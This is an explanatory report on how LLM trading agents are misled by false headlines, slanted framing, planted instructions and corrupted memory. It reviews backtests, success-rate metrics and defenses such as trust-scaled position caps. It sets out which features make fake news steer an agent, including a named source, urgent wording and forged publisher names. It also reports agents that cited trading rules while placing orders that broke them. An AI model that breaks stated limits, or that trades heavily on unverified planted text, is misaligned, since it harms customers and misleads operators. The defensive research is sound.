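# How LLM trading agents respond to manipulated or biased context

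## What an LLM trading agent reads and how its errors are measured

An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read market information and choose trades. Ordinary software then carries out the trades. Much of the information is text, such as news headlines, social media posts, the operator's instructions and notes on the agent's own past trades. Some of these agents trade real money, and Robinhood and two other retail brokers now let customers connect agents to their accounts (Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026). An agent that relies on text can trade badly if the text is false, slanted, badly worded or tampered with.

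False text could move prices long before any LLM traded. At 1:08 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within two minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143 points, or 1%, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* put the brief loss on the S&P 500 at $136.5 billion. The Associated Press announced that the report was false, and by 1:18 the Dow had fully recovered. The Syrian Electronic Army claimed the hack, and US prosecutors later charged members of the group over a series of intrusions that included it, according to the Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*.

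Who or what did the selling is still unclear. Some traders who spoke to Dawn thought programs had sold on the post itself. Others thought people had paused when they read it, and programs had reacted to the missing buyers. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an article in the journal Theory, Culture & Society, argues that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make any causal claim difficult. One market researcher doubted that professionals had sold at all, since they would first have checked Bloomberg or Thomson Reuters for the same news.

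In 2013, many news-reading programs simply counted positive and negative words. An LLM interprets whole sentences and can act on a kind of event that nobody listed in advance. But it can't determine whether the event happened any better than a word counter can, unless its input includes other evidence about it.

### One decision from start to finish

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent in enough detail to follow a single decision. The agent trades 56 large US stocks in a simulated account of $100,000 and makes decisions after the close of every fifth trading day. Software first assembles a prompt. One part describes whether the market appears calm or risky and gives the readings behind that judgment. Another lists the account's cash and each position's weight, gain or loss, and days held. The longest part gives each stock's recent returns and technical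 indicators, with at most three headlines from the last 72 hours. The software marks a story as confirmed if it appears in a regulatory filing, the company's own release or two independent outlets. A system prompt, which is the same for every decision, describes the task and the format of the reply.

The model responds once, with a machine-readable list of orders. An order can buy a stock up to some share of the account, sell part of a holding, or adjust a holding to a chosen weight. An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged.

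After the model replies, ordinary software handles its orders. If the software cannot parse the reply, the agent holds its portfolio. If an order names a stock that does not exist, the software skips it. The account cannot sell short or hold more than ten stocks, and no order may exceed 1% of a stock's average daily volume. The remaining orders fill at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. Restrictions like these are hard limits, meaning that software enforces them outside the model and no text given to the model can change them. The simulated market in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2024) also uses software to check the model's orders. In one example, an agent values a share at $28, sees a price of $29 and offers 1,000 shares at $29.50. Before any trade goes through, software checks that the seller has the shares and the buyer has the cash.

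These checks test only whether an order is possible and permitted, not whether the headline behind it is true, so a purchase based on an invented takeover bid passes all of them.

The operator's instructions also reach the model as text, and they have a strong effect. Wang added one rule to the prompt of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, asking for 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The agent's share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Lopez-Lira likewise found that agents kept to their assigned strategy even when it lost them money. This makes them useful, but it also means they will follow a badly worded rule. Putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee compliance, though. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on trading agents, describes tests in which agents cited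 the rules and sounded compliant but placed orders that broke them.

In Wang and Saxena's notation the whole step is a function,

$$\pi(m, x) = (\alpha, q, tp, sl),$$

where $m$ is the market snapshot (prices, volumes and indicators) and $x$ is the text. The outputs are the action $\alpha$ (buy, sell or hold), the number of shares $q$, and two price levels at which the position closes automatically, $tp$ to take a profit and $sl$ to stop a loss. Most of the studies in the following sections change $x$, leave $m$ alone, and look at what happens to $\alpha$ and $q$.

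### Four ways to corrupt the context

A single symbol for text hides differences that matter for defence. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, who studied agents that handle cryptocurrency, split everything the model receives at time $t$ into four parts and call the whole the context:

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the prompt, and $d_t$ is outside data, such as prices, headlines and account balances fetched from a broker. Fixed knowledge, $k$, is reference material that stays the same between decisions, and $h_t$ is the stored history of earlier exchanges and actions. The model turns a context into probabilities over possible actions, and the agent takes the most probable one. That action becomes part of the next context, so an error can persist in later contexts. A manipulation adds $\delta$ to at least one of these parts.

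| What goes wrong | Where it sits | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an invented resignation | $d$ | Anyone who can post where the agent's news feed looks |
| A slanted framing: wording, order or selection that favours one decision, with no false fact needed | $d$ or $p$ | A commentator with an interest, or the operator by accident |
| A planted instruction: text that the model takes as a command | $d$ or $p$ | For $d$, anyone who can post; for $p$, a user of the agent or someone with access to the system |
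| A corrupted record: a false entry in the stored history or the account ledger | $h$, or $d$ for a ledger the agent looks up | Someone with write access, an outsider whose earlier message the agent stored, or a software fault |

Researchers call these information injection, biased framing, prompt injection and, where the false entry is in the stored history, memory injection. A news feed can carry both a false fact and a planted instruction, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other. For example, an operator can tell the model to treat everything in the feed as data and ignore any instructions in it. This helps against a planted instruction but not against a false report of an arrest, which is already data. Wang and Saxena point out that an agent that acts on such a report breaks none of its own rules.

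The access an attacker needs varies just as much. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker with only a public social media account, who has no knowledge of the model or its prompt, no broker access and no capital. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) study both this kind of outsider and an insider who can alter the prompt of one agent in a team. They warn against ranking the two by success rate, because the insider starts with much more access. Writing directly to an agent's memory database requires system access, but Patlan and colleagues show that an outsider can sometimes get an agent to store a false entry just by talking to it.

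A false fact in an agent's input can also become a corrupted record in its memory. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of the chip maker NVIDIA on day 1. The agent stores the belief that the company is doing well and acts on it, buying 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A review starts only on day 9, after a loss, and by then deleting the headline would not remove the stored belief.

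To trace a loss to its cause, a reviewer needs provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and when it arrived. Ren and colleagues list four other things needed to reconstruct a decision: the agent's stated reasoning, a link from each order to the intention behind it, the model's version and settings, and any human approval. No study in their survey records all five, and the best record three. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for the missing records, because models can misstate why they acted.

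### Backtests, clean runs and two measures of performance

Most of the evidence on manipulated agents comes from backtests, which replay a strategy on past prices. A manipulated run should be compared with a clean run, in which the same agent trades on the same data without the manipulation. A comparison with the market would mix the effect of the manipulation with the agent's usual behavior, such as how much cash it holds.

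Total return is the change in the account's value divided by its starting value. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. If $V_t$ is the account's value on day $t$, then

$$\text{maximum drawdown} = \max_{t}\ \frac{\max_{s \le t} V_s - V_t}{\max_{s \le t} V_s}.$$

An account that starts at $100,000, climbs to $120,000, drops to $90,000 and ends at $110,000 has a total return of 10% and a maximum drawdown of 25%. A period with a higher return can also have a larger drawdown. In Wang's data, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2% in 2020 with a drawdown of 33.7%, and 12.1% from January to mid-November 2026 with a drawdown of 8.9%.

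The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, sets return against risk:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - R_f}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average return, $R_f$ is what a riskless asset would have paid, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the returns. A portfolio that averages 10% a year when Treasury bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

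Returns and Sharpe ratios are both noisy. When Wang repeated a run with the same model, changing only the random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. Over about a year of trading, the 95% interval around a typical run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide, enough to include both very poor and excellent strategies. A single attacked run that returns three percentage points less than a single clean run is therefore weak evidence of harm.

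Individual decisions can be steadier, but this needs to be checked for each model. As a null control, Wang and Saxena gave an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the same unmanipulated input ten times for each of 15 stocks. No stock's action or quantity changed in the 150 runs, so sampling noise cannot explain the changes they count as successful attacks. Larger models may be less consistent. Ren and colleagues report an experiment in which frontier models repeated themselves on identical financial tasks between 50% and 96% of the time. Without a null control, researchers could mistake this instability for the effect of manipulation.

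### Why the test period must come after training

A backtest is informative only if the agent receives no information from after the time of each trade. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, which pairs news published in the evening with that afternoon's closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when headlines were available only after publication and trades were made at the next opening price.

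Careful timestamps and clean inputs do not remove what a model remembers from training, because that knowledge is stored in the model itself, outside all four parts of the context. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models recalled exact economic and financial values from before the end of their training data and none from after it. Telling a model to respect the historical date did not prevent the recall, and neither did hiding names and dates, because models worked them out from small clues.

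*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents trade better over periods covered by their model's training data. It ran five published agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, over half a year in 2021 and half a year in 2024. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the Sharpe ratios of all five designs were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the two periods could differ in more than their overall return.

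A model's memory of past market outcomes can bias a manipulation test in either direction. It improves performance in the run without manipulation, which makes the damage from an attack look bigger. It can also make an agent look robust, because a model that already knows how the month ended has less need of the news it is shown. Li and colleagues altered key events, prices and indicators for ten stocks in 2022 and early 2023, inside the training period, and the five agents left 69% to 82% of their predictions unchanged. Li and colleagues interpreted this as the agents reciting what they had memorized, but someone testing false headlines on the same months could easily have interpreted it as resistance to the headlines.

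The remedy is to test on dates after the training data end. Na and colleagues do this, running all their experiments on the first quarter of 2026. The end date that vendors give can be wrong. Ren and colleagues describe an audit which found that the knowledge of 2026 models stopped three to six months before the stated date, an error that doesn't compromise tests starting after that date. Many researchers do not raise the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 papers for five common biases, including this one. No single bias was mentioned in more than 28% of the papers.

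### Counting changed decisions

The usual main metric is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which a manipulation changes the decision. Two definitions are in use, and they can produce quite different rates for the same behaviour.

Wang and Saxena count any change from the clean decision. For an injected text $A$ and $R$ repeated runs,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi^{(r)}(m, x \oplus A) \neq \pi^{(0)}(m, x)\right],$$

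where $\pi^{(0)}$ is the clean decision, $x \oplus A$ is the ordinary text with $A$ added, and the bracket counts 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. They compare the action and the quantity and ignore the two price levels.

Na and colleagues count only changes to the action that the attacker wants, and only on days when the clean agent would have done something else. With $y_i$ for the decision on day $i$ and $g$ for the attacker's target,

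$$\text{ASR}_{\text{target}} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i^{\text{clean}} \neq g,\ y_i^{\text{attack}} = g\}}{\#\{i : y_i^{\text{clean}} \neq g\}}.$$

Take ten days on which the clean agent buys four times and holds six times, and an attacker who wants it to buy.

| Clean decision | Decision under attack | Days | Any change? | Change to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Buy | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hold | Sell | 1 | Yes | No |
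| Hold | Hold | 3 | No | No |
| Buy | Hold | 1 | Yes | Not counted |
| Buy | Buy | 3 | No | Not counted |

Counting any change gives 4/10, or 40%, which measures how easily the agent is disturbed. The targeted measure gives 2/6, or 33%, which is how often the attacker can steer it. The number of days on which the agent buys rises from four to five, so the attacker's net gain is one purchase in ten days.

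The targeted measure is also hard to interpret without its denominator, the number of cases in which the attack could succeed. In one of Na and colleagues' set-ups, a team of agents built on the Chinese model Qwen3 already chose to buy on most days, so an attack aimed at buying could succeed in only 45 of about 300 cases. A high success rate over 45 cases is weaker evidence than the same rate over 270.

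A defence's false-positive rate is the share of genuine items or harmless decisions that it wrongly blocks. For example, a filter that stops 5 of 100 true headlines has a rate of 5%. A filter that blocks every headline stops all the false ones but leaves the agent without news. Wang and Saxena therefore want attack success reported at a fixed false-positive rate, since the features that make a fake convincing, such as a named source, also appear in real news.

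These rates don't measure financial losses. Na and colleagues tampered with the input of the agent that had the final say in a team and changed 97% of the decisions open to attack, yet the typical change had no effect on the account's value. An order to sell, for example, does no harm if the account holds no shares. Wang found a related result without an attacker, by giving agents on GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash headlines about the wrong companies. Over 18 pairs of runs, their returns were 2.2 points lower on average, with a margin of error from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The agents did favour stocks with good news, but good news barely predicted the following week's returns, so swapping the headlines removed little useful information. This result applies to large, heavily traded companies and headlines shuffled at random, whereas an attacker would choose which stock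 to target and when.

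## False headlines given to a single trading agent

Headlines about the wrong companies did little harm in Wang's backtests, but someone who wants to steer an agent can choose a stock and make up news about it. Wang and Saxena tested this in October 2026 by giving a simple agent false news about 15 US stocks and recording about 10,000 decisions.

### The agent and the false news

The agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt describes a trend-following trader who favours buying when a stock is above its 20-day and 50-day moving averages, favours selling when it is below them, and owns one stock at a time. The prompt also contains the day's price and technical indicators, the current position, the available cash and a block of news. Wang and Saxena chose this small model because a retail trader needs something fast and cheap enough to run on many stocks a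 day. They argue that a slower model would decide only after prices already reflected the news.

The false items used five techniques: stating a concrete false fact, asserting a change in market mood without facts, presenting one-sided evidence, inventing a panel of technical indicators, and attributing one conclusion to several sources. In a second set of tests, Wang and Saxena varied the invented event instead of the technique: takeovers and other corporate actions, trouble or share dealing among executives, regulators' decisions, earnings news, unusual options trading, economic news, and vague stories about a company's prospects. For comparison, they gave the agent planted instructions, such as claims of authority over it or orders to drop its policy.

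Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success.

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A concrete false fact | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claimed change in market mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information (3,750 runs)** | **61.7%** |
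| **Planted instructions (3,000 runs)** | **13.8%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's policy of trading on market information. An agent that acts on a false report is still following that policy, while one that obeys an order to abandon the policy is violating it.

The low figure for planted instructions may not hold for other agents. This agent has no tools, so the quarter of the instructions that tried to misuse tools could not work as intended. Without them, the rate is 16.2%. Agents that fetch web pages and call outside services are probably more exposed. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when planted instructions came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). False information and planted instructions also overlap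 a little, because the one-sided evidence came with an instruction to consider nothing else. Leaving that technique out raises the average for false information to 64%, so the overlap doesn't explain the gap between the two categories.

The null control produced no changes in 150 runs without added text, which rules out sampling noise but does not show what adding harmless text would do. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) included a control with added text, though it tested a forecaster that reads news and estimates the probability of an event, not a trading agent. Five false articles pushed 74% of eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it. Five balanced articles on the same topics pushed 30% across, so the falsehood accounted for 44 of the 74 percentage points.

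Wang and Saxena have no such control, but their results for individual stocks partly substitute for one. On Apple, Lumentum, Micron and SanDisk, the planted instructions changed none of the 200 decisions per stock, so adding text was not enough to change the agent's decisions there. False information still changed 74% of decisions on Apple and 40% on each of the others. On Amazon and the cloud company Nebius, planted instructions changed more than half the decisions, which suggests that almost any added text could change what the agent decided. The rates for false information on those two stocks, 87% and 81%, therefore probably overstate the effect of the false content.

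### What success depended on

False information changed the agent's decision in 34% of trials on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon, a wider range than the 51% to 79% between techniques. The agent's original decision may explain part of the difference between stocks. False information changed 68% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent would otherwise have held, and 48% on the five it would otherwise have bought. But Microsoft, which had the lowest rate, was also a hold. Each stock had only one decision made without false information, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that decision from the effects of the company's size, its industry or the model's familiarity with it.

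The success of some techniques depended much more than others on what the agent was about to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy, because the real indicators in the prompt already supported buying and outweighed the invented ones. A concrete false fact changed 69% of decisions to hold and all decisions to buy, since nothing in the prompt could contradict it.

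These figures depend on how successful attacks are counted. No attack changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock, but Wang and Saxena do not treat this as resistance. The agent was already going to sell without the false report, so a report that encouraged selling could not register as a change. A switch from hold to sell counts as a success even when the agent owns no shares, although it then has nothing to sell unless the account allows short selling.

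False good news changed the agent's decisions more often than false bad news in every matched pair of events. An invented earnings beat changed 71% of decisions, and an invented miss changed 22%. An invented friendly takeover changed 78%, and an invented blocked takeover changed 40%. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the agent usually starting with no holdings and no planned trade, so that good news could lead it to buy but bad news often left its decision unchanged.

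Of the seven kinds of event, regulatory stories had the highest average success rate, at 67%, and vague stories about a company's prospects had the lowest, at 26%. Individual regulatory stories ranged from 29% to 87%, so the category is at best a rough guide to whether a story will succeed. When a false event changed the decision, the new action was the one the story was meant to produce in 87% of cases. In most of the other cases, the agent cancelled a purchase after bad news. Only 9 of the 543 changes went against the attacker's aim. For the vague stories, the new action matched the intended one in 52% of cases, little better than chance.

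Prompting the agent to trade conservatively can reduce the risk, but not reliably. Averaged over five stocks, false events changed 70% of decisions in aggressive mode, 55% in medium and 28% in conservative. In conservative mode, they changed 0% of decisions on the three stocks the agent was about to hold, but 70% on the two it was about to buy. On Tesla, one of those two, false events changed fewer decisions in aggressive mode (50%) than in conservative mode. A conservative prompt makes the agent need a stronger reason to start a trade, so it doesn't help much once the agent has found a reason to buy.

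A strong false claim changed every decision in 60 runs, even when Wang and Saxena surrounded it with up to 240 other headlines. Those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the claim, so a denial might have reduced its effect more. The agent's response also depended on which company a story was about. Items naming another company changed only 7% of decisions, and about three quarters of those decisions were on Nvidia and the rest on Google.

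### Signs of credibility

The two most successful items were short reports of misconduct by senior executives. They changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the share of stocks affected runs from 78% to 100%.

Wang and Saxena then edited some of the strongest items one feature at a time. For one misconduct claim, removing either the source attribution or the urgent wording cut success from 100% to 0%, even though the alleged event stayed the same. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to the appearance of credibility, which is easy to fake. The drop to 0% comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs per version, so it shows that a single feature can determine whether an item succeeds, but not how often this happens.

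Lu and Zhang found that the named source of a false article did not change its average effect on their forecasters. They attributed the same false articles to a major news agency, an obscure site or a common outlet, and the forecasters' probabilities shifted by an average of 0.21 each time. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading policy gives weight to attribution even though a forecaster ignores it.

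How a model uses information about sources may depend more on the task than on the model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people and organizations. All the models favored a statement with a named source over one without, and most favored governments and newspapers over individuals. Lu and Zhang's main forecasters also used one of these models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It therefore used the source to choose between two contradictory statements, but not to discount a set of articles that mostly agreed. Repetition could also reverse the preference for better sources. An agent's preference for reputable outlets in a simple test is thus weak evidence of how it would treat a feed full of similar stories.

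### Other models, and a label that hid the problem

Wang and Saxena replayed five of the strongest items on larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o (2024) 44% and GPT-5 (2025), a reasoning model, 45%. They conclude that model size is a partial defense but reasoning is not.

The conclusion about reasoning is too strong, because the two models have similar averages but different weaknesses. False facts changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions and 43% of GPT-5's. Invented indicators changed none of GPT-4o's decisions, since that model could compare them with the real ones in its prompt, but they changed 60% of GPT-5's. False facts never changed GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks where it had no position, but often reversed them on the three where it was already long. These differences are rough estimates, because there were only three runs per item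 and stock.

In all of these runs, and in those behind the main 61.7% result, the false item came at the end of the news, under a label marking it as adversarial. False items in real news feeds carry no such label, so Wang and Saxena also placed the items at the top of the news as ordinary headlines. They compared the two formats on four models, with 12 false events and three stocks.

| Model | Changed when labelled | Changed when blended in |
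|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune when the false headline was labelled. Without the label, nearly half its decisions changed, though it was still the hardest of the four models to mislead. A benchmark that labels the false item measures whether a model heeds a warning, which only someone who already knows which item is false could give. The label didn't help GPT-4.1-mini at all, so the bias it introduces varies by model and has no standard correction. Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5 only with the label, so its 45% may understate its weakness by an unknown amount.

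The two formats differed in position as well as labelling, so the label may not account for the whole gap. Test format also changed behavior in *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models false notices asking for payments, passwords or changes of plan. When the models were not first asked to rate a notice's credibility, the rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average, and rose from 29% to 48% for Gemini-3.6-Flash.

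Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, the successor to Claude Sonnet 4.6, is more robust to prompt injection. That is only weak evidence about how it handles false news, because false news contains no instruction for the model to resist.

### What the false news did to the account

To measure financial effects, Wang and Saxena replayed the GPT-4o-mini agent on six stocks over two months, with $10,000 of the customer's money and up to $10,000 borrowed. A single false item made little difference, with average changes of $30 and $125. They then ran persistent campaigns, which repeatedly gave the agent false items that pushed it to buy (bullish) or to sell and stay out (bearish). The figures below are differences from the clean run.

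| Stock | Bullish: final value | Bullish: maximum drawdown | Bearish: final value | Bearish: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Google | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
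| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9** | **−$309** | **−4.1** |

Customers targeted by the bullish campaign ended up $1,309 richer on average, or $590 richer if Micron is excluded. They gained because the false news made the agent buy more and most of the stocks rose. Each bullish item pushed the agent into positions worth $16,000 to $17,000, about 80% of its buying power. At that size, a 10% fall in the stock would cost the customer about 16% of the original $10,000. The Apple account ended with a loss of $698 and a drawdown 15 points deeper.

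The gain from the bullish campaign does not show that the manipulation was harmless, because maximum drawdown rose on all six stocks and the customer carried a larger bet than the agent would otherwise have made. The bearish campaign lowered both average returns and risk. Someone who judged the agent only by its profits would have missed the bullish campaign and might have preferred the manipulated version. Six stocks over one two-month period are too few to estimate a typical gain or loss. Because the simulated trades did not move prices, the backtest also cannot show what would happen if many agents acted on the same post.

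### Was the agent wrong to act?

A trader who reads a credible report of serious misconduct should probably change their decision, and an agent that never did so would be useless. A changed decision is therefore not necessarily an error, even if the report turns out to be false.

People also act on false headlines, and it would be odd to hold a small language model to a standard that professional newsrooms have failed to meet. In April 2025, a false headline claimed that President Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump*, traced the earliest post to an account with about 800 followers. CNBC read the claim on air and Reuters repeated it. US stocks gained an estimated $2.4 trillion and lost it within minutes, once the White House denied the claim.

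Even the result on credibility signs can support this defense of the agent. It is sensible to ignore an allegation with no source and to give more weight to one that names a source. But a forger can easily add a source, so a named source becomes weaker evidence as fakes become more common.

Whether acting makes sense depends on how likely the report is to be true and on what the agent stands to gain or lose. Let $p$ be the probability that the report is true, $g$ the gain from acting if it is, and $\ell$ the loss from acting if it is not. Acting pays on average when

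$$p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the report only needs to be more likely true than false. If the price has already moved, so that the remaining gain is a quarter of the possible loss, the probability that the report is true has to exceed 80%.

There is evidence that little gain often remains once news is published. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reading of news about 100 large US companies with the stocks' price moves. The rank correlation was 0.119 over the day of the event and the next day, but only 0.023 from the first trade after publication. Of the earnings stories the study could match to an official filing, 72% appeared after the filing, typically about half an hour later. An agent reading earnings news therefore usually has an official document to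 check and loses little by checking it. News of a sudden arrest may have no such filing, so the case for trading quickly is stronger.

The objection also explains only why the agent bought, not why it bought so much. An agent that cannot verify a report can take a small position. Wang and Saxena's agent committed most of its buying power on the basis of a single unverified post, which is hard to defend even if buying was reasonable.

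Models sometimes act on information they don't believe. In Kanaan and colleagues' tests, models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests in notices they had rated untrustworthy. This was partly because the user had directly asked them to act. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, the pooled rate for distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. A trading agent falls somewhere between these two cases because it has a standing instruction to act on news.

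To determine how well trading agents judge news, a study would need pairs of true and false reports that match in form, with some evidence in the prompt that a careful reader could use to tell them apart. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a genuine one. Wang and Saxena did not, so their success rate measures how much an unverified post influences the agent, but not how well the agent judges news.

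### Why a filter that reads only the text falls short

Many existing filters are poorly suited to removing false reports before the agent sees them, because they look for planted instructions and a false report contains none. Feng and colleagues' trading system uses its model to check each item for instructions to an AI reader, and discards items that contain them. This check and a similar one for promotional text cut the success rate of openly planted instructions from 5.6% to zero, but invented facts succeeded in 22.5% of cases with or without the checks.

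A filter could try to recognize false reports instead. Wang and Saxena argue against this using the example of two reports of an arrest, one true and one false. The two can have the same length, tone, structure and attribution. They differ in whether the arrest happened, which is not a property of the text.

A standard result in statistics makes the limit precise. If TPR is the share of false items that a filter blocks and FPR is its false-positive rate, then

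$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le d(P_{\text{false}}, P_{\text{real}}),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the features of false and genuine news. It is 0 if the two look identical to the filter and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.1, a filter that blocks 5% of genuine news can block at most 15% of the false items.

The conclusion depends on how well the false articles imitate genuine news, and carelessly made ones may imitate it poorly. Lu and Zhang tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds unusually predictable, as machine-written text often is. They set it to block 5% of genuine articles, and it removed every false one. But when they generated the false articles differently, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest pushed 67% of eligible forecasts across 50%.

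Researchers cited in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote fake stories in the style of reputable outlets, which lowered a standard accuracy score for fake-news detectors by up to 38%. Detectors also flagged genuine news as fake after a model had paraphrased it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one generation of models quickly become less accurate on the next. Such detectors mostly detect how a text was written, so they could also flag a genuine company announcement written by a model.

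A small example shows why Wang and Saxena insist on a fixed false-positive rate. If 10 of 1,000 items are false, a filter that blocks 90% of false items and 5% of genuine ones would block 9 false items and about 50 genuine ones. Tightening the filter to catch the last false item could block many more genuine ones.

Warning an agent about misinformation can also make it much worse at handling genuine requests. When Kanaan and colleagues added a simple warning to the prompt of Gemini-3.6-Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but correct handling of genuine requests fell from 89% to 48%. An agent's accuracy on difficult news also doesn't show how often it raises false alarms on ordinary news. In *Frontier Financial Judgement*, Harris (2026) asked 14 agents which items of company news were new and important. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 got about the same share of the test stories fully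 right, 40% and 39%. On the ordinary articles around those stories, GPT-5.4 raised an apparent false alarm 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 35% of the time. These rates are approximate because analysts had not labelled the ordinary articles individually.

The test also needs genuine news that a filter could mistake for a false headline. Wang and Saxena's proposed protocol counts false positives on their null-control inputs, which are ordinary news about the 15 stocks. If that sample contains no real arrests, a filter could block every report of an arrest and still score well. A useful test would include the first reports of real scandals, resignations and investigations.

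### Limiting trades by trust in the source

An agent can't tell from the text alone whether a report is true, so Wang and Saxena recommend using other evidence and limiting what the agent may do when it has none. They tested some defenses and only proposed others.

| Defense | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger or reasoning model | Measured | 44% to 45% of decisions changed, against 65% |
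| Conservative settings | Measured | 28% changed, against 70% in aggressive mode |
| More ordinary headlines around the false one | Measured | No effect |
| Several agents | Measured | 9% changed with an aggregator, 74% with debate, against 75% for one agent |
| Acting only on claims the company has signed | Proposed | None |
| Agreement between independent feeds | Proposed | None |
| Smaller positions when confidence in a claim is low | Proposed | None |
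| A cap on position changes, scaled to trust in the source | Proposed | None |

Lu and Zhang restricted their forecaster to 2,000 common publishers, which removed the effect of false articles from obscure sites, but a forged publisher name restored the effect in full. The restriction therefore needs provenance that an outsider can't forge, such as a signed feed. A signature proves who issued a claim, but not that the claim is true, and early reports of real events often have no official confirmation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier review by Wang and Saxena, found that none of 15 academic trading systems both verified the source of news and checked it against other outlets.

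The proposed cap lets the agent read an unverified story but restricts how far it can act on it. Software gives each item a trust score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on whether it fits the market data, names the right company and agrees with other sources. One simple version of the limit would be

$$|\Delta| \le c \, s \, B,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the position's value, $B$ is the buying power and $c$ is the largest share of it that a fully trusted item may move. With $20,000 of buying power, $c = 0.5$ and a trust score of 0.1, the agent could buy at most $1,000 of stock instead of the $16,000 seen in the backtest. Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt limits like this early, because they need no new infrastructure and less time than checks across several feeds.

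The cap would depend on the score, which an attacker could raise by repeating one false story if copies count as agreement. A limit on each decision also wouldn't stop a campaign of false headlines, since sixteen purchases of $1,000 add up to the same $16,000. The cap would have to apply to the total position built on unverified news.

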